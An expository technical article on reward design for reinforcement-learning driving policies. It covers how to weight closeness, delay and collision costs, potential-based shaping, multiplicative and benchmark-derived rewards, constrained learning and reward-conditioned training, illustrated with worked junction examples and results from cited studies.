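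A designer can also run the ordering test on drives that differ only in closeness, but it is hard to find pairs that people agree on. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a wrecked one, but it is much less clear whether 20 seconds of delay is better or worse than four seconds of following too closely. The indifference test has the further problem that there is no national count of near misses to compare the weights with.

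Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the pass or fail of the ordering test with a score, which suits cases where a reward gets some rankings right and others wrong. A person ranks a set of drives, or gambles between drives, and the reward function ranks the same set by average return. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

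so it runs from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 practitioners, on the same food-and-water task, access to the score raised the rate at which they picked a reward that trained well by 41 percent.

The score depends heavily on which drives are compared. The running example has a completed trip, a parked car, a crash halfway, and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of that crash. With K = 100, the gamble averages −0.5 points, just below the parked car, so the reward ranks all six pairs as any sensible person would and scores 1. If the chance of a crash is instead one in a hundred, with the same weights, the gamble averages 8.95 points and beats the parked car. Most people would presumably still rather stay at home, so one pair is now in the wrong order and the score drops to 0.67. Testing λ this way would require drives with different amounts of closeness and delay.

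Abouelazm and colleagues found no framework for validating driving rewards other than the audit's eight checks. They object that some of these checks are impractical to do by hand, because nobody can examine every road situation for bad behaviour that the reward might encourage. They suggest software that generates critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating the checks.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of this in a different way, by searching all the states a formal model can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. The model combines the vehicle with a simplified version of its reward. One rule requires the safety reward to fall whenever the car is too near an obstacle, and another forbids other rewards from making up for that loss. If a rule fails, the tool returns a sequence of events that breaks it, which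 the designer can use to correct the reward before training. These rules test whether the reward changes in the right direction, but they do not determine how large λ should be.

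## Is the closeness cost a real harm or a training aid?

Two designers could agree on a value for λ and still disagree about why the car should lose points for driving close to other vehicles. One thinks that only outcomes such as arrival, delay and crashes matter. On this view, closeness is bad only because it sometimes leads to a crash, and the closeness cost helps the policy learn this sooner. The other thinks closeness is a harm in itself, because it frightens passengers and other drivers even when nothing happens, and because it carries a crash risk that is missed in a simulator where vehicles seldom stop suddenly.

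Knox and colleagues lean towards treating a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as a training aid. They follow the textbook advice that a reward function should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them, so they class this reward as reward shaping. They found some form of reward shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. They admit that the classification is subjective when nobody has written down the true objective. But their own list of what driving well involves includes passengers' experience and the effects on people in other cars, and closeness affects both.

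Abouelazm and colleagues cite research that links passengers' discomfort to the risk they perceive, and some of that research counts headway as part of comfort. They accept this view but leave headway out of their own comfort term because their risk term already covers perceived risk. The risk term therefore has to represent both danger and discomfort, and they do not measure how much of its weight each deserves.

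Whether the closeness cost is a real harm or a training aid determines what counts as a fault. If closeness is a real harm, a policy that gives up some progress to avoid it does what the designer wants. If the cost is only a training aid, it should not change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues explain that optimising a true cost harder can worsen other outcomes but not the drive as a whole, provided the weights are right. Optimising a training aid harder can make the whole drive worse.

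### A hint that cancels out

There is a way to give hints without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an extra reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a step, meaning the positions and speeds of everything in the scene, and s′ is the state after it. The discount factor is γ (gamma), and the potential Φ (phi) is any fixed function that gives each state a number. They proved that adding F to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. No other form of shaping guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

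To see why, take γ = 1 and let the potential fall by 2 points for every second by which the gap is shorter than the two-second margin. Suppose that the car closes in on another vehicle and then drops back, with one step per second:

| Time | Gap | Φ | Shaping reward F | Ordinary cost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 s | 0 | – | – |
| 1 s | 1.5 s | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 s | 1.0 s | −2 | −1 | −0.5 |
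| 3 s | 1.0 s | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 s | 1.5 s | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 5 s | 2.5 s | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −2.0 |

In this telescoping sum, the intermediate potentials cancel just as the route lengths do in the distance credit:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ₅ − Φ₄) = Φ₅ − Φ₀ = 0

If the car stayed one second behind the other vehicle for another minute, the shaping total would still be zero, while the ordinary cost would grow by 30 points.

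With a discount factor below 1, the discounted total over T steps is γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), which is also zero if the potential is zero at both ends. At γ = 0.99, a car that holds a one-second gap receives 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 point per step. This exactly offsets what the car loses to discounting by getting its closeness penalty back one step later, so it is not a net reward for tailgating.

Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, that potential-based shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state. Near-best policies therefore stay near-best, which matters because no trained policy is perfect. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the shaping terms cancel on every individual path, whatever the policy observes, so a simulator can compute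 the potential from vehicles the car cannot see, such as those hidden behind a building.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that for a simple learner that keeps a table of estimated values, such a hint has the same effect as starting the table at Φ instead of zero. The designer in effect supplies a first guess about how good each state is, which experience can then correct.

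### Crashes and the refund

The theorem needs a rule for how drives end. If a drive could end beside another vehicle with the potential still at −2, the car would never get its 2 points back, and the shaping would change which drives score best. Bahrpeyma gives the usual solution of setting the potential to zero in every final state.

A crash is also a final state, so on the step in which it crashes, the car regains the points it lost for closeness. The total for the drive is still right, because the car lost the same points on its way in, but a half-trained policy may respond to the regained points. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with a simulated agent that had to cross a line of lava through a single opening. Falling in ended the run with no reward and no penalty. Without shaping, 22.5 percent of runs early in training ended in the lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance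 to the goal, 53.3 percent did. A potential that followed the shortest safe path raised the share only to 28.9 percent, so the regained points probably don't explain the whole increase under the straight-line potential, which also draws the agent towards the lava.

They also tested something much like a closeness cost by lowering the potential on squares next to the lava. This had no detectable effect on how well the agent learned, and 56.3 percent of early runs still ended in the lava. One problem was that the only opening was next to lava, so the hint also discouraged the agent from going through it. A closeness cost would likewise discourage a car from merging into a tight gap when it has to. The experiment used small grids and ten training runs per setting, but it shows that a hint can leave the best policy unchanged and still be useless or harmful during training.

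Leaving out half of the formula is worse, because it opens the same loophole as rewarding an agent for moving closer to the goal without penalizing it for moving away. None of 20 runs learned the task with that reward. A driving reward has the same flaw if it credits the car for opening a gap but doesn't penalize it for closing the gap.

### What an ordinary closeness cost changes

A penalty for each second of closeness doesn't cancel out, so it can change which way of driving is best. Suppose a vehicle pulls in one second ahead of the car. If the car stays in its lane and eases off, it spends four seconds inside the margin and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. Steering onto the verge takes it out of the margin at once but brings a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing there. Either crash carries a penalty of 100 points.

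- Staying in the lane costs 0.1 + 4 × λ points on average.
- Steering onto the verge costs 1 point on average.

The car stays in its lane when λ, the weight on the closeness cost, is zero, but when λ is above 0.225 it drives onto the verge, which makes a crash ten times as likely. The extra road exits that Abouelazm and colleagues saw with their risk term may have the same cause. A potential-based closeness term would leave the car in its lane, because the car would regain all the reward it had lost when the gap reopened.

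A designer who regards closeness as a real harm would also want the car to stay in its lane, but would say the problem is the ratio of λ to K. With K at 8.6 million, the value that matches the American crash rate, the penalty is 86,000 points for moving onto the verge and about 8,600 for staying in the lane, so a λ of 0.5 doesn't change which is better. Knox and colleagues make the same argument about fuel. If the reward function prices fuel correctly, the car will still accelerate to avoid a crash, because the crash penalty is so much larger than the fuel penalty.

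A single term can also both represent a real harm and aid training. Hao calls the closeness cost in the robot-arm experiment a potential, but the full amount is subtracted from the arm's reward at every step, so the theorem does not apply. Hao says that the term changes the best policy, which is its purpose. The term also sped up learning. The median training run stopped colliding for good within 15,000 steps with the term, compared with about 127,500 without it. Doubling its weight, however, kept three of ten runs from learning to reach the goal.

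### Matching the form to the reason

If the closeness cost is a training aid, the designer can make it potential-based or gradually reduce its weight, λ, to zero. The second option reverses Knox and colleagues' schedule, which raises the collision penalty. Reducing λ to zero works only if the simulator is realistic. If the simulated vehicles ahead rarely brake hard, a policy that keeps training after λ reaches zero can gain reward by closing the gap again.

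The designer may also revise a potential during training. Bahrpeyma cites an extension of the theorem in which each step uses the old potential for the state the car leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again. If the software updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

If closeness is a harm, both remedies are wrong. Closeness can still frighten passengers after training ends, so the penalty should remain. Pulling away does not undo the fright, so the car should not get its points back. A penalty per second suits a harm that lasts as long as the closeness does. The designer then has to justify its size, as with any other penalty. In the running example, λ = 0.5 and a time penalty of 0.1 point per second mean that avoiding one second inside the margin is worth five seconds of delay. That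 is a claim about people's preferences, which the designer could check by asking them.

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when a real aim is rewarded in a form suited to a training aid. The team wanted a small simulated race car to follow another at a comfortable distance, neither too near nor too far. They put these comfort aims into a potential, which they proved cannot affect which policy is best, and gave ordinary reward only for meeting the main target. With the comfort terms, the trained car kept the minimum distance 55 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent without them. It stayed within the maximum distance 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without them, so it had probably moved closer to satisfy that aim.

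The study added four comfort terms at once, so the effect of the minimum distance alone is unknown. The shaping was also not quite neutral in training, because its formula leaves out the discount factor, which was set to 0.99. This omission leaves 1 percent of the potential as an ordinary reward at every step.

### Closeness as a stand-in for crashes

A middle position is that the closeness cost represents the expected cost of crashes. With K = 100, the tight turn at the junction has an expected crash cost of 0.1 point, spread over two seconds inside the margin, so on this view λ should be 0.05.

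But the reward already includes the collision penalty K. If the simulator produces these collisions at the right rate, the average return for taking the gap is already 0.1 point lower. Adding λ = 0.05 takes off another 0.1, as if K were 200 for this turn, which is the double counting that Knox and colleagues warn about in their audit. At 0.1 point per second of delay, the car would wait up to two seconds instead of one to avoid the turn. The penalty for crashes that involve no other vehicle is still only 100 points, so the car would accept almost twice the risk of hitting a barrier to avoid a given risk of hitting another car.

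In principle, a collision penalty alone discourages the risky driving before a crash, because an action that makes a crash more likely lowers the average return. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that it ignores such driving, so they add a risk penalty to a full collision penalty. A better reason to add one is as a training aid, because crashes are rare and the collision penalty is therefore hard to learn from.

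Overlap may also explain a result in *DriveVLM-RL*, which combines a collision penalty with a reward of between 0 and 1 at every step. The policy learned to drive safely even with the penalty set to zero. However, a crash still reduced the total reward by cutting off all later reward. The paper calls the step-by-step reward "shaping", but Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to it because it depends only on the current state and is not a difference of potentials.

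Overlap gets much worse if the closeness cost estimates the chance of crashing at any time from now on. Suppose the two seconds of the turn consist of 20 steps, with the risk spread evenly over them. The expected future crash cost is 0.1 point at the first step and falls steadily to 0.005 at the last. Subtracting the current estimate from the reward at every step adds up to a penalty of 1.05 points, more than ten times the true expected cost, because it counts the same possible crash repeatedly.

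Such an estimate belongs in the potential. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential for a state is the best return the car can still expect from there, and a likely crash lowers that return. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing self-driving cars, uses a potential in a related way. It trains a predictor of future collisions, but long stretches without a crash give the predictor little to learn from, so it adds a potential difference at every step to provide a signal. These differences telescope when summed, so adding the potential back at the end recovers the collision estimate on its original scale.

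The middle position does hold for crashes that the simulator leaves out. To avoid double counting, the closeness cost should then be

λ = K × (real crashes per second of closeness − simulated crashes per second of closeness)

If the simulator produced only half of the collisions in the junction example, λ would be 0.025. Hao's results fit this account. With pillars of the size used in training, the arm reached its goal without contact about equally often with the closeness cost (94.3 percent of runs) and without it (92.5 percent). The cost helped only with larger pillars, a hazard missing from training. Adding the missing hazards to the simulator would be a more direct remedy, but Hao did not try training with pillars of varying size.

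With K = 100, missing crashes can account for at most 0.05 of a λ of 0.5 in the junction example, and the remaining 0.45 would have to represent people's fear and annoyance. With K at 8.6 million, a λ of 0.5 corresponds to one extra crash in about 4,800 hours of driving inside the margin. Missing crashes could easily account for all of that λ, so a designer who also wanted λ to reflect fear would need to set it higher.

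## Alternatives to adding the terms together

Because λ and K are hard to choose, some designers look for alternatives to adding progress and danger together. They multiply the two, end the drive at the first crash, rank one above the other, or cap the danger and maximise progress under the cap. None of these designs needs a hand-set λ, but each still determines how much closeness the car accepts for a given amount of progress.

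### Multiplying progress by penalty factors

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a policy in CARLA with progress as the only source of reward:

reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed during the time step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car drives properly and lower when it does not:

| What the car does | Factor |
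|---|---|
| Drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Drifts from the lane centre to the lane marking | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Exceeds the speed limit by up to 8 km/h | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Would hit something within a second at its present motion | 0.5 |
| Breaks up to six comfort limits | falls from 1 to 0.5 |

The drive ends after a major fault, such as a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for other major faults.

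The factor for low time-to-collision can be translated into a λ. In the running example, a car at 10 m/s earns 0.1 point per second, so a factor of 0.5 takes away 0.05 point per second. At 20 m/s it takes away 0.1. In general,

hidden λ = (1 − factor) × progress credit per second

If this factor applied only inside the two-second margin, two seconds of turning at 5 m/s would remove 0.05 point, far less than the 1 point lost in a ten-second wait. Jaeger and colleagues make the penalty much heavier by keeping the factor at 0.5 for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At 10 m/s, that removes 2.5 of the trip's 10 points, as much as a λ of 1.25 would over the two seconds, so the duration of the penalty works as a weight.

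Unlike a sum, a product applies no penalty while the car stands still, and the factors alone can never make moving score worse than standing. A small factor therefore cannot keep the car at the junction for ever, as a large λ can in a sum. The policy cannot learn to deliberately wait out the 50-second penalty after a near miss and then drive on at full credit, because its inputs do not show whether the penalty is still active. Only the network that estimates future reward during training receives that information.

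### What a crash forfeits

When T is 1 point, a car that crashes loses reward mainly because it can no longer make progress. Without discounting, a car that crashes after 10 percent of the route loses 91 points, 90 for the remaining progress and 1 for the crash itself. If it crashes after 90 percent of the route, it loses only 11 points, though the crash is no less harmful to the people in the other vehicle. In the running example, where K is 100 and a trip is worth 10, the car would lose 109 and 101 points in the same two crashes.

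The policy cannot exploit this by driving recklessly near its destination, because its inputs do not include the remaining distance either, so it learns one level of caution for the whole route.

Discounting makes the loss from a crash more even along the route, but also smaller. Jaeger and colleagues trained on routes of 1 km with a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step. A car at 10 m/s earns 0.1 points per step under their reward, so even an endless drive has a discounted total of only 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. A crash loses about 11 points early in the route and 7.3 after 90 percent of it. A ten-second wait reduces the 10 points to 3.7. If going immediately leads to a crash with probability p, it scores 10 − 11 × p on average, so waiting scores higher only when p is above 58 percent. Choices on the road are seldom this stark, since braking briefly is often enough to avoid a collision,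 but the calculation shows how little caution the reward itself encourages.

The 90-second rule adds to the pressure to accept a short gap. A car that waits more than 90 seconds forfeits the rest of its route, so it loses only 1 point more by crashing than by waiting too long. On the busiest road in the earlier calculation, the average wait for a 7.5-second gap was already about 80 seconds.

This reward also fails the ordering test from Knox and colleagues' audit, because it gives 49 points to a car that crashes halfway and zero to one that stays parked. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an untrained policy does not learn to stay parked.

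The method needed an extra term when it was moved to nuPlan. A nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that has finished has no more progress reward to lose. Policies therefore drove aggressively to collect progress early. A survival bonus, given at every step until a major fault, was added to fix this and makes up 60 of the 100 available points. Under this formula, a car that never moves scores 60 and one that crashes halfway scores about 50, so the nuPlan version passes the ordering test. It is still very lenient, because driving matches parking's average score even when the car crashes on about four trips in five.

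### The policy that waited at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an older and widely used driving policy for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up credits for matching a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute at each step. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets full credit for speed.

Traffic lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. After about 2 million training steps, one Roach policy had learned to stay stopped when the light turned green, because it would soon earn reward again for waiting at the next red and waiting carried no risk of a collision. In many training runs the policy later unlearned this, but the finished policies still drove unusually slowly towards green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached the light, then sped up to 5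 m/s after passing it. The CaRL reward gives no such incentive to wait, because a route offers only 100 points in total, however long the car takes.

A separate failure appeared when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch, the number of simulated steps behind each adjustment of the network. Larger mini-batches make it practical to train on many simulators at once. The table gives CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction:

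| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the Roach policy got stuck standing still on many routes, which earned it good credit for position and heading but lost it the credit for speed. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape this behavior.

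The simpler reward is not clearly better at its own best setting, because it scored 38 against 34 and training runs of the same reward varied by 3 and 7 points. Its advantage is that it kept improving with scale. The driving score reached 64 after 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, compared with 31 for a similar policy trained on 10 million steps. The experiments compare whole reward functions, so they do not show how much the time-to-collision factor contributed.

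The rule-based planner PDM-Lite still scored higher, at 73. It has advance information about which kind of dangerous scenario is coming. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4, which may have helped it avoid collisions.

### Why a factor needs a floor

If a reward multiplies its terms and any of them is zero, the car scores zero whether it moves or not, and the policy has nothing to learn from. An untrained policy drives jerkily and breaks the comfort limits at almost every step. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a factor to stay above zero if the car cannot avoid breaking its rule early in training, but they allow zero for driving in an oncoming lane. *OPTED* (2026) similarly gives progress credit only while the car is close to the centre of a lane and pointing along it.

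*Beyond Policy Support* puts a floor under every factor, not only the one for time-to-collision. Its reward at each step is

reward = progress × six factors − road-edge penalty − time-to-collision penalty

The factors cover the road area, lane position, direction, speed, time-to-collision and comfort. Comfort cannot fall below 0.5 and the others cannot fall below 0.1, so poor driving reduces the credit for progress without reversing it. A car in a bad position still gains by driving out of it. However, the factors are multiplied together, so two at 0.1 leave 1 percent of the credit and three leave 0.1 percent, which may be too little to learn from.

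With the factors alone, a car dangerously close to another would still score more by moving forward than by standing still. Subtracting a penalty for closeness when time-to-collision drops below 0.95 seconds can reverse this, and an ordinary weight sets the size of that penalty relative to progress. If the car collides, the whole 3.2-second plan scores −5 and the car gets no credit for anything afterwards. If a step at the speed limit earns 1 point, as the scaling of the progress term suggests, a clean plan earns up to 27.5 points, so here too the forfeited progress matters more than the stated penalty.

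### Benchmark scores used as rewards

Benchmarks also have to score a drive with a single number, and researchers now train policies directly on these scores. The two most relevant benchmarks are nuPlan and NAVSIM, which draws on the same recordings as nuPlan. In nuPlan, the planner drives for 15 seconds and keeps revising its plan. NAVSIM takes a single four-second plan and checks it against traffic that moves as it did in the recording.

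The nuPlan and NAVSIM benchmarks both multiply some terms and average others. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that one failure among the multiplied terms makes the whole score zero, while a high score on one averaged term can make up for a low score on another. The weights below come from nuPlan's documentation (nuplan-devkit), *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) and *Latent-WAM* (2026), which also gives the formula for a third benchmark, HUGSIM.

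| Score | Multiplied | Averaged, with weights |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | at-fault collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving, too little progress | progress 5, time-to-collision 5, speed limit 4, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM, version 1 | at-fault collisions, leaving the road | progress 5, time-to-collision 5, comfort 2 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | as version 1, plus wrong-way driving and red lights | progress 5, time-to-collision 5, lane keeping 2, two comfort terms 2 each |
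| HUGSIM | collisions, leaving the road, share of the route completed | time-to-collision 5, comfort 2 |

Version 2 of NAVSIM also waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver in the recording broke it too, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) reports that this version also scores the plan again from situations near the plan's endpoint and multiplies the two scores.

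The first three scores give closeness the same weight as progress, but their time-to-collision term is pass or fail. A nuPlan drive fails the term if time-to-collision ever drops to 0.95 seconds, and a NAVSIM plan fails it at 0.9. After one failure, further near misses don't lower the score. Following another car one second behind at the same speed doesn't lower it either, because time-to-collision is then infinite.

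Vehicles behind the car have little effect on NAVSIM and nuPlan scores. NAVSIM ignores them in its time-to-collision check, nuPlan checks mainly for vehicles ahead and crossing traffic, and neither normally penalises the car when a moving vehicle hits it from behind. At the junction in the running example, the car could turn in, settle in its lane and force the next driver to brake hard without losing any points. A policy optimised on these scores therefore learns not to close in on another vehicle within the next second, but is not rewarded for keeping the two-second margin.

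The scores also imply how much collision risk a car should accept to make progress. In a nuPlan scene where the human driver crossed at once, a car that waits and covers 30 percent of the human's distance scores (5 × 0.3 + 5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.78 if everything else is in order. Crossing at once scores 1 without a collision and 0 with one, so it has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a collision is below 22 percent. If waiting left the car with less than 20 percent of the human's distance, waiting would score zero, and crossing would have the higher expected score unless a collision were certain.

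NAVSIM sets no minimum for progress, so a car that starts from rest and stays there can keep 7/12 of the score (0.58) in version 1 and 11/16 (0.69) in version 2. Driving scores higher if it ends in a collision less than 42 percent of the time in version 1, or less than 31 percent in version 2.

Changing the weights changes which plans score highest. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) lists a planner, Qwen-Drive, whose training reward weights progress at 6, time-to-collision at 4 and comfort at 2, instead of the standard 5, 5 and 2. Under the standard weights, a near miss that raises progress from 30 to 100 percent lowers the score, because it gains 3.5 twelfths for progress and loses 5 twelfths for time-to-collision. Under Qwen-Drive's weights, the same near miss raises the score, because it gains 4.2 twelfths and loses 4.

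Experiments confirm that a policy's behavior reflects the terms in its reward. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a policy trained only on the safety terms of NAVSIM version 2 scored 98.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but made little progress, and its overall score was 72.0. Adding progress to the reward raised the overall score to 82.4. Part of this gain is automatic, since the overall score includes progress. *CARE-Drive* (2026) added a bonus for safe progress to the reward of a planner that already trained on the version 1 score. A bonus weight of 1 raised the score from 88.74 to 88.84, and a weight of 2 lowered it to slightly below 88.74. This is unsurprising, because the original reward was the test score itself.

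For one version of their nuPlan policy, Jaeger and colleagues replaced the multiplied factors for time-to-collision, speed and comfort with added terms in nuPlan's own proportions, and doubled the amount of training. The overall score in replayed traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9. Comfort improved most, from 89 to 97, while the collision score hardly changed. They advise against this reward in general because a car that never moves gets full marks for time-to-collision, speed and comfort, and a similar additive reward made the policy worse in CARLA. The additive reward works in nuPlan because each simulation starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed.

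### Putting safety strictly first

Another way to avoid weights is to rank the aims. The car compares its options on safety first and looks at progress only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. This is called a lexicographic order. A rulebook is a more general version, in which the designer states which rules outrank which and may leave some pairs unranked. (The priority levels in Abouelazm and colleagues' reward are different, because that reward still adds the levels together.)

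Taken literally, strict priority for safety keeps the car parked. Progress matters only when two options are equally safe, and driving always carries more risk of a crash than staying parked. A weighted sum approaches strict priority as K grows without limit.

Rewards that contain only the top level of such a ranking give the car no reason to move, as with the collision-only reward in *DriveMind*. Jaeger and colleagues point out that another system, which penalised only collisions and leaving the road, would do best by standing still in traffic that reacts to the car. It learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers, and because it was trained in replayed traffic, which doesn't react and so runs into a stationary car.

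Ranking becomes usable once safety is a threshold. Every option below a set level of risk counts as equally safe, and progress decides among them. Take four options at the junction, with made-up but plausible risks:

| Option | Chance of a crash | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Take the five-second gap | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| Wait for a larger gap | 1 in 10,000 | 10 s |
| Wait for an empty road | 1 in 100,000 | 60 s |
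| Stay at the junction | none | no end |

With strict priority, the car stays at the junction. With a threshold of 1 in 5,000, the car rules out the five-second gap and chooses the ten-second wait, the quickest remaining option.

A weighted sum can make the same choice. At 0.1 point per second, the ten-second wait loses 1 point and lowers the chance of a crash by 0.0009, so it is worthwhile if K is above about 1,100. Waiting another 50 seconds loses 5 more points and lowers the chance by only 0.00009, so K would have to be above about 56,000. The threshold of 1 in 5,000 therefore has the same effect as any K between those two values. Tightening the threshold to 1 in 50,000 selects the empty road, as would a K above 56,000, and loosening it to 1 in 500 selects the five-second gap, as would a K below 1,100.

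The two methods do differ for options on the same side of the threshold. If waiting one more second would cut the risk from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 60,000, a car with the threshold would not wait, because both risks count as safe. A car using the weighted sum with K at 10,000 would wait, because the lower risk adds 1.5 points and the extra second subtracts only 0.1. The threshold also rejects any option that is even slightly too risky, however much time it saves.

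Applying the ranking to closeness instead of crashes gives the same result. If the car's first priority is to minimize time inside the two-second margin, it never joins a busy road where it cannot always keep that margin. The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could serve as the threshold.

### Setting a limit and letting the weight adjust

Constrained reinforcement learning starts from a limit instead of a price:

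maximise average return without the closeness cost, subject to average closeness ≤ d

where d might be one second inside the margin per trip. The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts by itself. The policy maximises return − λ × (closeness − d), and after each round the software updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average closeness − d))

The step size η (eta) is a small positive number. If the car was too close for too long, λ rises and the penalty for closeness increases in the next round. If the car stayed under the limit, λ falls, but never below zero.

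The junction shows how this works. Taking the five-second gap means two seconds inside the margin, waiting ten seconds means none, and with the usual time and crash costs the two options tie at λ = 0.45. Set the limit at one second on average, η at 0.1 and the starting weight at 0.3:

| Round | λ | The car | Seconds inside the margin | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | goes | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | goes | 2 | 0.5 |
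| 3 | 0.5 | waits | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | goes | 2 | 0.5 |

From then on, λ swings around 0.45 and the car takes the gap every other time, which meets the limit exactly on average. A smaller η would make the swings smaller. By choosing the limit d, the designer in effect chooses λ. If d were two seconds or more, λ would fall to zero and the car would always go, whereas if d were zero, λ would rise past 0.45 and the car would always wait.

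A limit still has practical advantages over a weight. People can argue about seconds of closeness per trip more easily than about points. The limit can also stay the same if an engineer changes the units of the progress term, because λ adjusts to them. The designer can also read from the value at which λ settles how many points of return one more permitted second of closeness would bring.

However, a limit that suits a quiet road may be impossible to meet on a busy one. If joining the main road requires 30 seconds inside the margin and the limit is ten, λ keeps rising until the car no longer makes most trips. The limit also applies to an average over many drives, so the car may use its whole allowance on the few roads where driving close to other vehicles saves the most time. The method also gives no incentive to stay below the limit if doing so would lengthen the trip even slightly.

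When the limit is on crashes, the multiplier replaces K. This limit is harder to train with than a limit on closeness, which is common enough to measure in every round of training. If the limit is a realistic crash rate, most rounds contain no crash, so the multiplier drifts towards zero and jumps when a crash happens.

A design that starts from a limit can still end up with a hand-set weight. *Beyond Policy Support* states a strict limit on how far a planned path may depart from the interactions between vehicles in its recorded data. That limit is impractical to compute directly, so the training uses estimates and subtracts penalties with fixed weights. The researchers tried several weights for one of these penalties, and a weight of 1 worked better than the smaller and larger ones.

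## Training one policy on many weightings

The methods so far all fix a weight, a penalty factor or a limit before training. If the trained car is too timid, the engineers have to change that number and train again. Reward conditioning avoids the retraining by training a single policy on many weightings and giving it the current weights as an input, alongside the car's speed and the positions of other vehicles.

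### How the weights become an input

The method has four steps:

1. At the start of each simulated drive, the software draws a random set of weights for each car. In the running example, one car might get λ = 0.3 and another λ = 1.2.
2. The policy network receives each car's weights together with that car's observations. All the cars share one network.
3. The simulator computes each car's reward with that car's own weights, and training adjusts the network to raise all of these returns.
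4. After training, an engineer fixes the weights at one setting for the car to drive with.

At the junction, taking the five-second gap and waiting ten seconds score the same at λ = 0.45. If the software draws λ evenly between 0 and 2, just under a quarter of the cars draw a value below 0.45 and do best by going. If the wait is 30 seconds, the tie moves to 1.45, and almost three-quarters of the cars do best by going. The network therefore trains on many examples of both choices and can learn how the better one depends on λ and the traffic. An engineer can then try λ = 0.5, see the car wait, and try 0.4 without retraining the network.

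In self-play, random weights also make the traffic more varied. Each car receives its own weights but not those of the others, so it cannot tell in advance whether an approaching car will drive cautiously or recklessly and has to learn to cope with both. Distelzweig and colleagues used ten such weights in the policy whose settings they changed one at a time.

### GigaFlow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method at Apple on a very large scale. In their simulator, GigaFlow, a single policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and the policy never trained on human driving. The main terms of its reward are these, with speeds in m/s:

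| Event | Points | Weight in training | Weight for safe driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | fixed | fixed |
| Collision | −(α + 0.1 × speed) | α from 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Each comfort limit broken, per step | −α | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Reversing, per second | −α | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |
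| Moving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s, per second | +0.0025 | fixed | fixed |
| Time, per second while moving | −0.000025 | fixed | fixed |

Smaller terms cover position and direction in the lane. No term penalizes closeness to other vehicles. The time penalty is negligible and doesn't apply while the car is stopped, so the incentive to hurry comes mostly from discounting. With a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a 30-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 10 percent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training so that a car with a high red-light penalty would never gain by running one.

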